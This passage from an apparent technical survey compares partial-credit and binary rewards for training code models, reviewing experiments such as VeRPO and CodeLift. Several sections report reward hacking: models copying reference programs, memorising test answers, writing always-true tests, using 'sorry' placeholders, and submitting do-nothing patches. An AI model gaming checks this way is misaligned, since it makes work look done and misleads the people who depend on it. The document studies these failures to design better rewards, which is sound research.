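Sijwali and Saha, by contrast, give a program 0.6 out of 1 for running and printing anything. They based their reward levels on how programs failed. In their benchmark of contest problems, about 60% of failed programs printed the wrong output, 25% printed nothing, 8% ran out of time and most of the rest crashed.

Many of the wrong outputs were nearly right. In one of Sijwali and Saha's examples, the program prints the correct number after the label "Result:", which a strict test rejects. The ladder is meant to lead the model in stages towards fixing such small errors. They also found it useful for diagnosis, because it shows whether a model struggles with syntax, crashes or output.

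But the ladder also makes safe answers very attractive. Given their own breakdown of failures, a failed attempt would earn about 0.49 on average if wrong outputs passed no tests, while printing anything earns 0.6. A real attempt would then have to succeed about 22% of the time to match the safe answer, and the best model in their benchmark solved 14.3% of problems. If programs with wrong output passed a fifth of the tests on average, the threshold would fall to about 13%. The ladder's effect therefore depends heavily on how good the failed attempts are.

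Their training results can't show whether the ladder works. They started with a 1.3-billion-parameter model already trained on example solutions, then tested it and three further-trained versions on 20 problems each. The starting model wrote valid Python for 9 problems. Two of the versions trained by reinforcement learning did so for only 3 and 5, even though valid syntax is the first thing the ladder rewards. The third version, which continued training from one of these, wrote valid Python for 12, and one of its programs passed at least one test. With only 20 problems, the difference between 9 and 12 could easily be chance, and the third version had also had more training.

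The reported average rewards also don't seem to match the reward formula. Sijwali and Saha give 40% of the total reward for a security scan, which every program passed, and 60% for the ladder score. With 12 valid programs out of 20, the average should be at least 0.47, but they report 0.41. The evaluation apparently scored programs by a different rule.

The experiment's main limitation is that it has no binary-credit baseline, so its results can't show that partial credit caused the improvement. Sijwali and Saha list that comparison as future work, call the experiment a pilot, and warn against reading too much into it.

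Wang, Li and Cheng (2026) test the same idea much better in *DHRCL*. They trained Qwen3-8B on Python problems, ran every setup three times and averaged the scores over six benchmarks. A model trained with a binary reward scored 47.9. To isolate the effect of the milestones, they also compared versions of their own method that differed only in the reward. The version that gave credit only for the share of tests passed scored 48.4. The score rose to 49.0 with added credit for valid syntax, to 48.8 with added credit for running without an error, and to 49.7 with both.

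The 1.3-point gain is modest, but it is larger than the variation between runs and in the opposite direction from the Lua result. The complete method, which also rewards similarity to a reference solution, reached 50.3. Compared with the binary model, it cut the share of programs that had syntax errors, crashed or timed out from 20.1% to 13.6%. The share that ran but gave a wrong answer rose by 4.1 points, nearly two thirds of that reduction, and the share of correct programs rose by 2.4 points.

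In the first stage of training, valid syntax earned as much credit as passing every test, so the size of the credit doesn't explain why this model didn't exploit it. A more likely reason is that the model was already good at Python. Before training, 75% of its programs ran without an error and 45% were correct, so it risked little by making a real attempt. Wrong programs could also earn something for each test they passed, which the Lua reward did not allow. Wang and colleagues also kept the version of the model that solved the most validation problems, so they would probably have discarded a version that began to exploit the milestones late in training.

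*Kevin* (2025), a model trained to write fast programs for graphics chips, supports the idea that weak models are most at risk. In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference program it was supposed to replace. The researchers argue that when a model can't produce a correct program, such copies may be the only answers with a positive reward, and GRPO's rescaling then reinforces them strongly. They switched to a 32-billion-parameter model, but it still sometimes rewrote the easy operations and left the important ones untouched. They had to add a rule giving zero reward to any answer that used the existing library's operations.

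*AuXSpec* (2026), which trains models to turn descriptions of programs into specifications that a computer can check, added similar rules to a staged reward. The staged reward let the model learn from most groups in which no attempt fully succeeded. But a model could have passed the test stages by writing a test that is always true, so a test counts only if it uses something the model has defined. The researchers also had to block commands that make unfinished work compile, including `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof.

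## Do models trained on the share of tests passed become better programmers?

In *DeepCoder*, Luo, Tan and colleagues (2025) used a binary reward to train an open model, DeepCoder-14B-Preview, for two and a half weeks on 24,000 programming problems. They decided against rewarding the share of tests passed because they thought the model might learn to print the answers to tests it could see, or "incorrectly converge on passing simple edge cases".

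The model's score on LiveCodeBench rose from 53.0% to 60.6%, so a binary reward gave it enough to learn from. But the team did not train a second copy on pass rates, so we can't tell from this result whether the worry was justified.

Their choice of tests matters too. For problems with hundreds of tests, the team ran only the 15 with the longest inputs. In the pairs task, brute force would run out of time on those inputs, so even a pass-rate reward might have given it very little credit. The team also dropped problems with fewer than five tests, after finding that these encouraged the model to recognise common tests and print memorised answers. Such a program can earn full marks under a binary reward too.

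### Two short experiments

Other teams have chosen to reward pass rates. In *X-Coder* (2026), a program that doesn't compile scores −2, one that compiles but passes no tests scores 0, and any other program scores up to 5 in proportion to the tests it passes. The team says this gives the model more to learn from and speeds up training.

In *Klear-Reasoner*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared the two rewards by training copies of an 8-billion-parameter model for 100 steps. The copy trained on pass rates scored 61.0% on LiveCodeBench, versus 59.2% for the copy trained with a binary reward. The researchers argue that a program that fails only on unusual inputs still contains something worth learning, and that graded scores make the training updates less erratic.

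The evidence for a benefit from training on pass rates is the 1.8-point gap on LiveCodeBench. They also cite the higher average reward during training, but a program's pass rate can never be lower than its binary score, so the average would be higher even if both models wrote identical programs.

Mistral got the opposite result with a larger model. *Magistral* (2025), its report on training models to reason, lists pass-rate rewards among the approaches that did not work. Mistral's usual reward gave 0.1 for an answer in the right format and another 0.9 if the program passed all of 20 randomly chosen tests. When the company trained a 24-billion-parameter model for 250 steps with a reward proportional to the tests passed, the model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench than with the usual reward.

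Mistral's training method discards any group of attempts that all get the same score. With the proportional reward, it discarded a third as much data and training went faster. Both models trained for 250 steps, but the one with the binary reward needed more sampled programs to complete them. A comparison at equal compute would have been more favorable to partial credit and might have closed the small gap between the models.

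Mistral guesses that partial credit encouraged wrong programs and made the scores depend on minor differences between implementations. It also noticed that the model's answers, which include its reasoning, lengthened more slowly under the proportional reward. In a separate analysis, Mistral found that longer answers went with higher rewards, so the slower growth may have contributed to the lower score, or it may have been an effect of some other problem.

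The two experiments may have had different results because partial credit helps at first and then stops helping, and Su and colleagues stopped after 100 steps. But the experiments also differed in the model, the data and the details of the algorithm, which could explain the results instead. Testing these explanations would require a longer run in which only the reward changes.

### The same comparison over 768 steps

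Li and colleagues did this with three models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B reason at length before answering, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct does not. The researchers trained all three with GRPO, and the DeepSeek model again with RLOO.

Each run lasted 768 steps. In every step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 64 tasks, and the researchers then updated it once using those attempts. The training set had 3,521 tasks from LiveCodeBench and the practice site LeetCode, so a run went through it about 14 times. The test set had 403 newer tasks from the same two sources.

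The table gives the results on the test set. Pass@16 is the share of tasks that a model solved with at least one of the 16 programs sampled per task.

| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass-rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
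| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

On pass@1, three of the four gaps are 0.3 points or less, which is about one task out of 403. For Qwen3-4B, the pass-rate model was 2.2 points worse. This larger gap could still be luck, because Li and colleagues report no repeated runs, and the binary-reward Lua models with identical settings differed by about three points.

The pass@16 results are more consistent, with the pass-rate model behind in all four rows by 1.7 to 2.3 points. Splitting the scores by source gives eight comparisons for each metric. The pass-rate model was ahead in four and behind in four on pass@1, but behind in seven and level in one on pass@16. If the reward made no difference, all four rows would still favour the binary reward about one time in 16, so the pass@16 results are suggestive but not conclusive.

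In three of the rows, the two models were about equally likely to solve a task in one try, but the pass-rate model solved fewer tasks when given 16 tries at each, so its attempts seem to have become less varied. A possible reason is that a pass-rate reward trains the model towards whichever failed approach scores best, while a binary reward produces no update on a task the model always fails, so the model keeps trying different approaches. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

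The binary reward also wasted more samples in this experiment. Both models wrote 1,024 programs per step, including those in groups with identical scores, from which a model learns nothing. The binary model learned from fewer groups but still did at least as well by the end.

### Almost the same tasks solved

Under GRPO, the DeepSeek model trained with partial credit took an early lead, but it solved almost the same training tasks as the version trained with a binary reward. A task counted as solved if a version succeeded at least once in a set of attempts. Both versions solved 2,650 tasks and both failed 774, so they agreed on 97% of tasks. Of the remaining 97 tasks, one version solved 52 and the other solved 45. This suggests that partial credit did not open up tasks that a binary reward could not reach.

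The binary and pass-rate versions either both solved or both failed 94% of the tasks in the test set. Only the binary version solved another 15, and only the pass-rate version solved another 8. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five.

High agreement is partly expected, because the two versions started from the same weights and some tasks are easy or hopeless for any model of this size. The researchers don't report how often two runs with the same reward agree, so it is hard to judge whether 97% is unusually high. But agreement at that level does rule out a large set of tasks that the model could learn to solve only with partial credit.

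Li and colleagues also tried to keep the early lead by training on pass rates for the first 256 steps and on a binary reward for the remaining 512. The resulting model scored 40.6% on pass@1 and 57.8% on pass@16, almost exactly the same as the model trained on a binary reward throughout. By the end, it had neither the early lead nor the loss of variety. Giving harder tests more weight did not beat the binary reward either.

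The DeepSeek model eventually solved about 77% of its training tasks at least once, so a binary reward would eventually have provided a learning signal on most of them. The experiment therefore doesn't test warm-ups on tasks that a model can never solve without help.

### Following a single update

Li and colleagues found that during training, programs often passed some of their tests but not others. Excluding groups in which all 16 scores were the same, 47.2% of attempts scored strictly between 0 and 1, and 77.5% of groups contained at least three different scores. The missing benefit is therefore not explained by programs tending to pass all their tests or none, which would make the pass rate add little to a pass/fail score.

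So the model was getting plenty of graded feedback. The researchers next asked whether that feedback pushed it towards correct programs.

They took a version of the DeepSeek model from early in a pass-rate run and collected tasks on which all 16 attempts had failed. For each task, they had DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, write solutions until one passed every test, and dropped the task if none did. This left 392 tasks, each with a correct solution that the model being trained had never seen.

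They then made one small GRPO update from each group of failures. If $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that it gives answer $y$ to task $x$, and $\eta$ for a small step size, the update is

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta \sum_{i=1}^{16} A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Each gradient term is the change in the weights that would make attempt $y_i$ more likely, and the advantage $A_i$ scales it. The researchers measured how this changed the probability of the known correct answer $y^*$:

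$$\Delta = \log \pi_{\theta'}(y^* \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that learning from the failures made the correct answer $y^*$ more likely. Under a binary reward, $\Delta$ is exactly zero because every advantage is zero. Under the pass-rate reward, its values clustered tightly around zero. For comparison, the researchers added a reworded copy of the correct answer to each group and gave it a score of 1. The probability of $y^*$ then rose noticeably under both rewards.

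To find out why the model learned so little from failed attempts, they repeated the update with one attempt at a time on 20 randomly chosen tasks. In many groups, some attempts raised the probability of the correct answer and others lowered it, so their effects mostly cancelled out when added together.

This result calls for caution because the probe tracks the probability of one particular answer, $y^*$, written by a different model. An update could help the trained model find its own correct solution without making $y^*$ more likely. The comparison doesn't fully rule this out, because it uses a reworded copy of $y^*$, which is about the easiest thing to learn $y^*$ from.

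The probe also covers only one step, and the researchers acknowledge that effects may build up over many. This matters because the pass-rate model was ahead early in the same kind of run. If it learned almost nothing about correct programs from groups of failures, its lead must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from groups that already contained a correct program or from small general improvements that this measure doesn't detect.

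### Which failures got the credit

The cancelling suggests that pass rates often rank failed programs in the wrong order. Li and colleagues illustrate this with the brute-force program that passed 84% of its tests. The task is to take a grid of whole numbers and return a grid in which each number is replaced by the product of all the others. Each product is given as its remainder after division by 12345.

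The program passes most of the tests but still needs a new method. It multiplies all the numbers together and then divides the product by each entry in turn. Taking remainders along the way would keep the product short enough to avoid the time-out, but the division would then give wrong results. For example, if the grid holds only 100 and 200, the result for 100 should be 200. The full product is 20,000, which leaves a remainder of 7,655 when divided by 12,345, and dividing 7,655 by 100 gives 76.55. A correct program can avoid division by multiplying everything before an entry by everything after it.

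To see how common such misrankings are, the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 to compare every failed program from the 392 tasks with the correct solution and explain what was wrong. They sorted the failures into two main kinds. A fixable program was close to the correct solution and needed only a small repair. An unproductive one used a different basic method, was too slow, or relied on a rule of thumb that happened to pass many tests.

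Of the 392 groups, 318 contained both unproductive and fixable programs. In 116 of those 318 (36.5%), the best unproductive program passed more tests than the best fixable one. In 225 of the 392 groups (57.4%), the update reinforced at least one unproductive program and made at least one fixable program less likely.

These numbers depend on labels from a language model that could see each program's pass rate, so Li and colleagues repeated the labelling with a second judge, GPT-5.4, and with three other sets of instructions. The first set hid the pass rate, the second asked for strong evidence before calling a program unproductive, and the third made the judge stricter about calling a program a near miss.

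| Instructions to the judge | Unproductive program ahead, DeepSeek-R1 | Unproductive program ahead, GPT-5.4 | Conflicting update, DeepSeek-R1 | Conflicting update, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.5% | 28.8% | 57.4% | 23.0% |
| Pass rate hidden | 37.4% | 34.4% | 41.9% | 26.6% |
| Strict about unproductive programs | 32.2% | 36.0% | 21.7% | 21.5% |
| Strict about near misses | 36.7% | 37.4% | 38.9% | 23.8% |

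The first finding holds whichever judge is used. The best unproductive program ranked first in roughly a third of the groups that had both productive and unproductive programs. The second finding depends much more on the judge. With GPT-5.4, the share of conflicting updates falls from over half to about a quarter.

Even a figure above half would be weaker evidence against the reward than it seems, because a group counts as having a conflict if at least one fixable program scores below the average and at least one unproductive program scores above it. If a group had five programs of each kind and pass rates were pure noise, with each program equally likely to land above or below the average, it would contain a conflict about 94% of the time. The researchers don't report the usual mix of programs, so 94% isn't a proper benchmark, but it shows that a reward can produce many conflicts and still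 rank failures better than chance.

The first finding is also consistent with partial credit making little difference. In almost two thirds of the groups that had both fixable and unproductive programs, the best fixable program scored at least as well as the best unproductive one. Pass rates seem to be a noisy guide to which failures are worth building on.

The labels have another weakness, which changing the judge doesn't fix. Each judge compared the failed programs with a single correct solution, and the researchers counted a program with a different core method as unproductive. Many programming problems have several good solutions, so a program one small bug away from a valid alternative could have been mislabeled as unproductive.

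### Larger models, worse tests and habits

Li and colleagues trained models with 4 to 7 billion parameters on Python contest problems, without tuning the training settings separately for each reward. Size alone doesn't seem to explain their result, since Mistral's model was several times larger. In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) got no better results with a 30-billion-parameter software-repair agent. Training on the plain pass rate collapsed early, and a version that balanced new fixes against keeping existing functions working only matched the binary reward.

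The quality of the tests could matter more. Su and colleagues point out that open collections of programming problems contain faulty tests that reject correct programs. If one of a task's 20 tests is faulty, a correct program earns nothing under a binary reward but 0.95 under a pass-rate reward. The LeetCode tasks that Li and colleagues used came with tests that known solutions had passed, and Mistral also cleaned its tests before training. Partial credit may therefore be more useful on data with more faulty tests than it was in either experiment.

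The evidence so far suggests that training models on the share of tests passed brings little or no lasting benefit and probably makes their output somewhat less varied. The evidence that it teaches them to chase the proxy is weaker. Only Qwen3-4B did clearly worse on new tasks than its copy trained with a binary reward, and a single run with noisier updates could produce that gap. Li and colleagues do not report that the average share of tests passed rose while the number of full solutions stalled.

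The researchers found programs that relied on rules of thumb or were fitted to the tests, as the DeepCoder team had feared. But they counted these together with slow programs and programs that used a different method, so we don't know how many were written to pass the tests rather than solve the problem. All the labelled failures also came from one early version of one model. To show that pass-rate training causes this behavior, researchers would have to compare the failures of a fully trained pass-rate model with those of an otherwise identical model rewarded only when every test passes.

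## Can partial credit be repaired by weighting the tests?

A pass-rate reward weights every test equally. Several teams have kept partial credit but changed the weights, hoping to rank failed programs more sensibly.

Xu and colleagues give an example of the problem with counting every test equally. The task was to change pandas, a Python library for data tables, so that accessing any of three internal classes produced a warning and the classes no longer appeared in a list of exposed names. An existing function for building blocks of data had to keep working. Of the nine tests, three checked the warning (one for each class), one checked the list, and one checked the existing function. The model passed the other four on all eight attempts.

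One attempt added the warnings but got the list and the function wrong, and it passed seven tests. Another got the list and the function right but missed the warnings, and it passed six. The attempt with one correct behaviour therefore had a higher pass rate than the attempt with two, only because the warnings had more tests.

Repeated tests like these are common. In R2E-Gym, the collection of software-repair tasks that Xu and colleagues trained on, 43% of the tests belong to families that run the same check on different inputs. Most families are small, but a few are large enough to dominate a pass rate.

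Most tests are also easy. *Beyond Binary* tested programs written by Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, before training, and called a test easy if more than 80% of the programs passed it. In TACO, a large collection of contest problems, 53% of the problems had test sets in which over 90% of the tests were easy. The figures for two other collections were 58% and 57%. Training makes the imbalance worse because tests of medium difficulty become easy too.

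### More points for harder tests

The obvious remedy is to make hard tests worth more. *MiMo* (2025), a report by the electronics company Xiaomi on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, does this with a method inspired by olympiad subtask scoring. Xiaomi's team sorts each problem's tests into difficulty levels by how often solutions from several models pass them, then gives each level its own points.

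Xiaomi tried two rules for awarding points. The soft rule divides a level's points equally among its tests and gives a program the share for each test it passes. The strict rule awards a level's points only if the program passes every test in that level and in all easier levels.

In the pairs task, suppose the eight short lists form an easy level, the two long lists form a hard one, and each level is worth half the points. The brute-force program now scores 0.5 instead of 0.8. Suppose also that the program with the right method and a small bug passes only the two long lists. Its score rises from 0.2 to 0.5 under the soft rule but drops to 0 under the strict rule, because it fails the easy level. Strict scoring makes sense when harder tests build on easier ones, but a small bug can make a program fail the easy tests and still pass the hard ones.

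Xiaomi published its comparison of these rules only as a graph. A similar weighting by Li and colleagues did not beat a binary reward.

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, got a much better result with another way of favouring later tests. They run the tests in order, stop at the first failure, and square the share passed up to that point:

$$R = \left(\frac{k}{K}\right)^2$$

Here $k$ is the number of tests passed before the first failure and $K$ is the total. If the short lists come first, the brute-force program scores $0.8^2 = 0.64$. An attempt at the right method that fails after passing two tests scores 0.04. Such attempts must now succeed more than 62.5% of the time to beat brute force on average, down from 75%. This result depends heavily on the order of the tests, because brute force would score zero if a long list came first.

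They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model with three rewards and tested them on two sets of LiveCodeBench problems.

| Reward | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 62.65 | 55.21 |
| Binary | 64.22 | 55.36 |
| Linear partial credit | 68.23 | 59.86 |
| Squared partial credit | 70.40 | 61.57 |

Even the linear reward beat the binary one by four points or more, which is hard to reconcile with the results of Li and colleagues. The binary reward barely improved the model. Fu and colleagues trained partly on prompts that asked the model to correct its own failed programs, so groups with no correct answer may have been common. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the model succeeded often enough to learn from the binary reward. This difference could explain the disagreement, but Fu and colleagues did not test it.

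### How easy tests dominate the average

VeRPO, the method that *Beyond Binary* proposes, starts from a calculation of what goes into a group's average score. Let $w_j$ be the weight of test $j$, and let $p_{ij}$ be 1 if attempt $i$ passes that test and 0 if it fails. The attempt's score is

$$r_i = \sum_j w_j p_{ij}$$

Setting every weight to $1/K$ gives the ordinary pass rate. Now average this score over the $N$ attempts in the group and change the order of the sums:

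$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_j w_j p_{ij} = \sum_j w_j \rho_j$$

where $\rho_j$ is the share of attempts that pass test $j$. The average is a weighted sum of the tests' own pass rates. Easy tests have a $\rho_j$ near 1 and there are many of them, so they supply most of the total. *Beyond Binary* calls this cardinality bias. An attempt beats the average mainly by passing more easy tests than the others do, and progress on a few hard tests barely registers.

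The high average isn't harmful in itself. Subtracting it from an attempt's score gives

$$r_i - \mu = \sum_j w_j (p_{ij} - \rho_j)$$

A test that every attempt passes contributes zero to this sum, whatever its weight. The problem comes from easy tests that attempts sometimes fail, especially when one mistake makes many of them fail together.

*Beyond Binary* gives an example with 100 easy tests, each passed by 95% of attempts, and 10 hard ones, each passed by 20%. One program passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones. Another passes 50 easy tests and five hard ones. If every test counts equally, attempts pass 97 tests on average, so the first program falls 7 short and the second falls 42 short. The program that made progress on the hard tests gets a much larger penalty.

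Making hard tests worth more doesn't necessarily reverse this. If each test's weight is $e^{-2\rho_j}$, an easy test is worth 0.15 and a hard one 0.67, but the scores are still 13.5 and 10.85 in favour of the first program. VeRPO therefore also divides each weight by the number of tests with a similar pass rate:

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\alpha \rho_j}}{\hat N(\rho_j) + \delta}, \qquad \hat N(\rho_j) = \sum_k \exp\left(-\frac{(\rho_j - \rho_k)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

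The term $\hat N$ is a soft count of tests with similar pass rates. A test with the same pass rate adds 1, and one with a very different pass rate adds almost nothing. The width $\sigma$ controls what counts as similar, $\alpha$ (set to 2) controls how strongly the formula favours hard tests, and $\delta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In the example, $\hat N$ is about 100 for the easy tests and 10 for the hard ones. The first program now scores 0.135, below the second program's 0.41.

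It's less clear whether the program should win. It fails half of the easy tests, and it's impossible to tell from its pass rates whether it has one small bug or is wrong almost everywhere.

VeRPO adds the advantage from these partial-credit scores to one calculated from full success. Full success is worth slightly less the more tries the model needs. In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had up to four tries at each problem and saw the results of running its code after each. Compared with GRPO and a binary reward, VeRPO raised pass@1 by an average of 3.12 points over six benchmarks. The largest gain, 8.83 points, was on Codeforces problems from the CodeElo benchmark. With only one try per problem in training and testing, the average gain was 1.26 points.

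The team also trained versions with parts of the method removed or replaced.

| Reward, with up to four tries | CodeElo | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, standard GRPO | 31.61 | 30.50 |
| Pass rate only | 29.41 | 29.64 |
| VeRPO weights only | 37.62 | 31.14 |
| VeRPO's full-success part only | 34.68 | 30.64 |
| Full success plus pass rate | 35.75 | 32.00 |
| Full success plus difficulty weights | 35.11 | 30.57 |
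| Full success plus VeRPO weights | 40.44 | 33.07 |

About three of the 8.83 points don't come from partial credit. VeRPO scored 34.68 on CodeElo with partial credit switched off, perhaps because it favours solving problems in fewer tries and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Adding the plain pass rate raised the score by only another point, much as the results of Li and colleagues would suggest. Weights based on difficulty alone scored slightly lower than the plain pass rate. VeRPO's weights, which also correct for the number of similar tests, scored almost five points higher than the plain pass rate.

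That is good evidence that the correction helps on CodeElo, but the size of the benefit varies. On LiveCodeBench, the correction added one point over the plain pass rate. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the whole method gained 2.9 points on CodeElo instead of 8.8, although it gained 6.3 on LiveCodeBench.

### In a repository, doing nothing passes most of the tests

Contest programs are written from scratch, so an empty answer usually fails. A software-repair agent starts from a repository, the files of a working program, and submits a patch, a set of changes to those files. Most of the tests check existing behaviour and pass before the agent does anything, and only a few check the requested change.

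Suppose a task has 100 tests of existing behaviour and two of the change. A patch that changes nothing scores 100 out of 102, or 0.98. If a failed attempt passes neither new test and breaks $b$ existing ones on average, the safe-answer formula says that a real attempt is worthwhile only when its chance of success satisfies

$$p > \frac{b}{b+2}$$

With two broken tests, the threshold success rate is 50%. Xu and colleagues' model initially fixed 26% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real software issues. At that rate, doing nothing scores better on average than attempting a fix if failed attempts break an average of more than about 0.7 tests.

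In their experiment, pass-rate training collapsed. The team had decided in advance to stop any run whose validation score stayed below the untrained model's for 30 steps, and the pass-rate run's last evaluation was at step 50. A binary reward under the same settings kept improving the model.

To find out why, the researchers took patches from their more successful CodeLift run and scored them by pass rate. The average loss for patches that broke more behaviours than they fixed was 3.71 times the average gain for patches that made net progress. In steps 49 to 51 of the pass-rate run, patches that left the pass rate unchanged received 58.3% of all the positive advantage. The researchers conclude that the reward taught the model to be overly conservative.

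The second figure comes from the end of a failed run, so it may describe the result of the collapse as much as its cause. A model that has already stopped making useful changes will produce many patches that don't change the pass rate. The 3.71 ratio doesn't have this problem because it comes from another model's patches. Of the experiments with pass-rate rewards, this one comes closest to proxy chasing, because the model became worse at fixing bugs than before training while the reward favoured leaving the code alone.

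Training on repository tasks can also collapse without partial credit. In *SWE-Master* (2026), an agent trained with a binary reward kept checking its own work and often ran out of budget before submitting a patch. Its average reward fell until training collapsed. Making the agent submit whatever it had when the budget ran out prevented the collapse. In *What Broke & Why*, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on about 280 repository tasks with a binary reward lost nearly all variety in its output within 30 steps. The collapse in Xu and colleagues' experiment is still evidence against the pass-rate reward, because the binary run differed only in its reward, but they trained each version of this model only once.

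### Counting behaviours instead of tests

CodeLift tries to count separate behaviours. Nobody has labelled the tests by behaviour, so it infers the groups from the patches. If two tests pass on exactly the same patches, CodeLift treats them as one test group. If two patches pass exactly the same tests, it treats them as one patch group. Each test group $g$ then gets a weight based on how many patch groups fail it:

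$$d_g = \frac{\text{patch groups that fail } g}{\text{all patch groups}}, \qquad w_g = \frac{d_g}{\sum_h d_h}$$

A patch's score is the sum of the weights of the test groups it passes. In a made-up example, a task asks for two new features, A and B, and has ten tests. The model submits four patches.

| Patch | Feature A (1 test) | Feature B (1 test) | Old function (3 tests) | Everything else (5 tests) | Pass rate | CodeLift score |
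|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, changes nothing | fail | fail | pass | pass | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2, adds A, breaks the old function | pass | fail | fail | pass | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3, adds A and B, breaks the old function | pass | pass | fail | pass | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 4, changes nothing | fail | fail | pass | pass | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Weight | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | | |

Patches 1 and 4 have the same results, so there are three patch groups. One group fails feature A, two fail feature B, two fail the old function and none fails the rest. Dividing the shares that fail (1/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 0) by their sum gives the weights in the last row. The three tests of the old function now count together as one test, and the five tests that every patch passes have zero weight.

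Subtracting the group's average pass rate gives an advantage of +0.075 to each of the two patches that change nothing and −0.025 to patch 3. With CodeLift's scores, those two patches get 0 and patch 3 gets +0.2. In the pandas task, the same rule gives 0.375 to the patch with one correct behaviour and 0.625 to the patch with two.

The groups depend on which patches are sampled. Without patch 2, the tests for A and B would have had identical results and CodeLift would have merged them, even though they check different features. Xu and colleagues use eight attempts per task, so such accidental mergers are probably common. But a merger does little harm while no patch implements one feature without the other, and CodeLift recalculates the groups at every step.

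CodeLift also gives credit within an attempt. Whenever the agent runs its own tests, CodeLift saves the state of the code and later scores it with the same weights. The actions leading up to a saved state get an advantage based on that state's score instead of the final one. In one attempt, the agent fixed a version-number parser in NumPy, a numerical computing library, and all eight tests passed. It then rewrote the parser, and five of the tests failed. Scoring only the final patch would have given the whole attempt an advantage of −0.524. CodeLift gave the repair +0.143 and kept −0.524 for the rewrite.

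The table shows pass@1 on Verified and on 266 Python issues from SWE-bench Pro, which has harder tasks that often involve several files.

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.00 | 12.17 |
| Binary | 34.63 | 16.54 |
| Harmonic mean of new and existing pass rates | 34.45 | 16.92 |
| VeRPO, adapted | 34.45 | 19.50 |
| CodeLift, final patch only | 35.83 | 19.88 |
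| CodeLift | 38.30 | 20.16 |

CodeLift beat the binary reward by 3.67 points on Verified and 3.62 on Pro. When each model had eight attempts, its lead grew to 6 points on Verified (62.8% against 56.8%) but shrank to 1.5 on Pro (43.2% against 41.7%). Li and colleagues saw a pattern similar to the one on Pro with plain pass rates, which did worse relative to a binary reward when models had more attempts.

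The reported 95% confidence interval for the gain on Verified is 2.1 to 5.3 points. That interval accounts for chance in which issues were in the benchmark, but not for randomness in training, which could be substantial. After step 180, the binary model's validation score fluctuated between 30.4% and 35.0%, a wider range than the gap between the two methods. CodeLift's score stayed between 35.8% and 36.2%, though, so its lowest score in that period was still above the binary model's highest.

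Results from a second model, Qwen3-Coder, are somewhat reassuring. Trained on a different set of tasks, it did better with CodeLift under both RLOO and GRPO, though its gains in pass@1 on Pro were smaller, at 1.65 and 0.99 points.

It is harder to say which part of CodeLift produced the gain. Without the scoring of saved states, its lead over the binary reward on Verified is only 1.2 points. That scoring added the other 2.5 points, although it rarely changed the reward. Over 210 training steps of 512 attempts each, the researchers counted 1,047 intermediate stretches of work that received their own credit, or about one per hundred attempts if that count is complete. A change this rare could still matter, but some of the 2.5 points may just be variation between training runs. On Pro, almost all of the gain came from the test weights.

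### What the working versions share

Xu and colleagues adapted the MiMo idea by giving each test a fixed weight of 1, 2 or 3 according to how often earlier patches had passed it. Performance declined, and that run's last evaluation was also at step 50. The weights may have been too small to offset failed attempts that break many existing tests. In the task with 100 existing tests and two new ones, tripling the weight of the new tests changes the threshold from $b/(b+2)$ to $b/(b+6)$. This helps if a failed attempt breaks two tests, but a mistake in a widely used function can break 20, and then the threshold is still 77%.

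The adapted VeRPO did much better, although it beat the binary reward only on Pro. Its formula would also put patch 3 first in the made-up task. But it groups tests by how often they pass, not by which patches pass them. Half the patches pass feature A's one test and half pass the old function's three, so VeRPO puts all four tests in one group and weights them equally. The old function therefore counts three times as much as feature A. This is a plausible weakness in repositories, but the comparison is not quite fair to VeRPO, which was built for contest problems and adapted here by another team.

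The harmonic mean of the pass rates for new and existing tests is the most informative of the weaker versions. It gives a score of zero to any patch that passes no new tests. This prevented the collapse, but the resulting model only matched the one trained with a binary reward on both benchmarks. Giving no reward for an unchanged repository seems to remove the worst harm, but any gain over a binary reward has to come from some other change.

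Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) get the same protection differently in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They reward the share of requested checks that pass, but give zero if the patch breaks any existing test. A patch that changes nothing also gets zero, so the agent loses nothing by trying. This weakens the training signal, since all four patches in the made-up task would score zero and the model would learn nothing from them.

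They used this reward to train Kimi K2.7 Code, a model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks. The model improved on all six external benchmarks they tried, including four released after they collected the training tasks. On DeepSWE, where the task is to add features to existing software, its score rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. So a model trained on partial credit can still improve on new tasks. They had no copy trained with a binary reward for comparison, so the gains may come more from the tasks than from the scoring rule.

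Before this training, the model already came close to solving many DeepSWE tasks. Its median failed attempt passed 86% of the requested tests, and 84% of failed attempts broke nothing. When a model is this close, partial credit mostly ranks near misses, and the model gains little by playing safe.

*WEAVE* (2026) uses tasks that combine several changes that depend on one another, and caps the credit for each change at the credit for its least complete prerequisite. For example, if a new report depends on a new database table and the table passes half its tests, the report can earn at most half credit. The full reward also includes the share of new tests passed, a bonus for a complete solution and a penalty for breaking existing behaviour.

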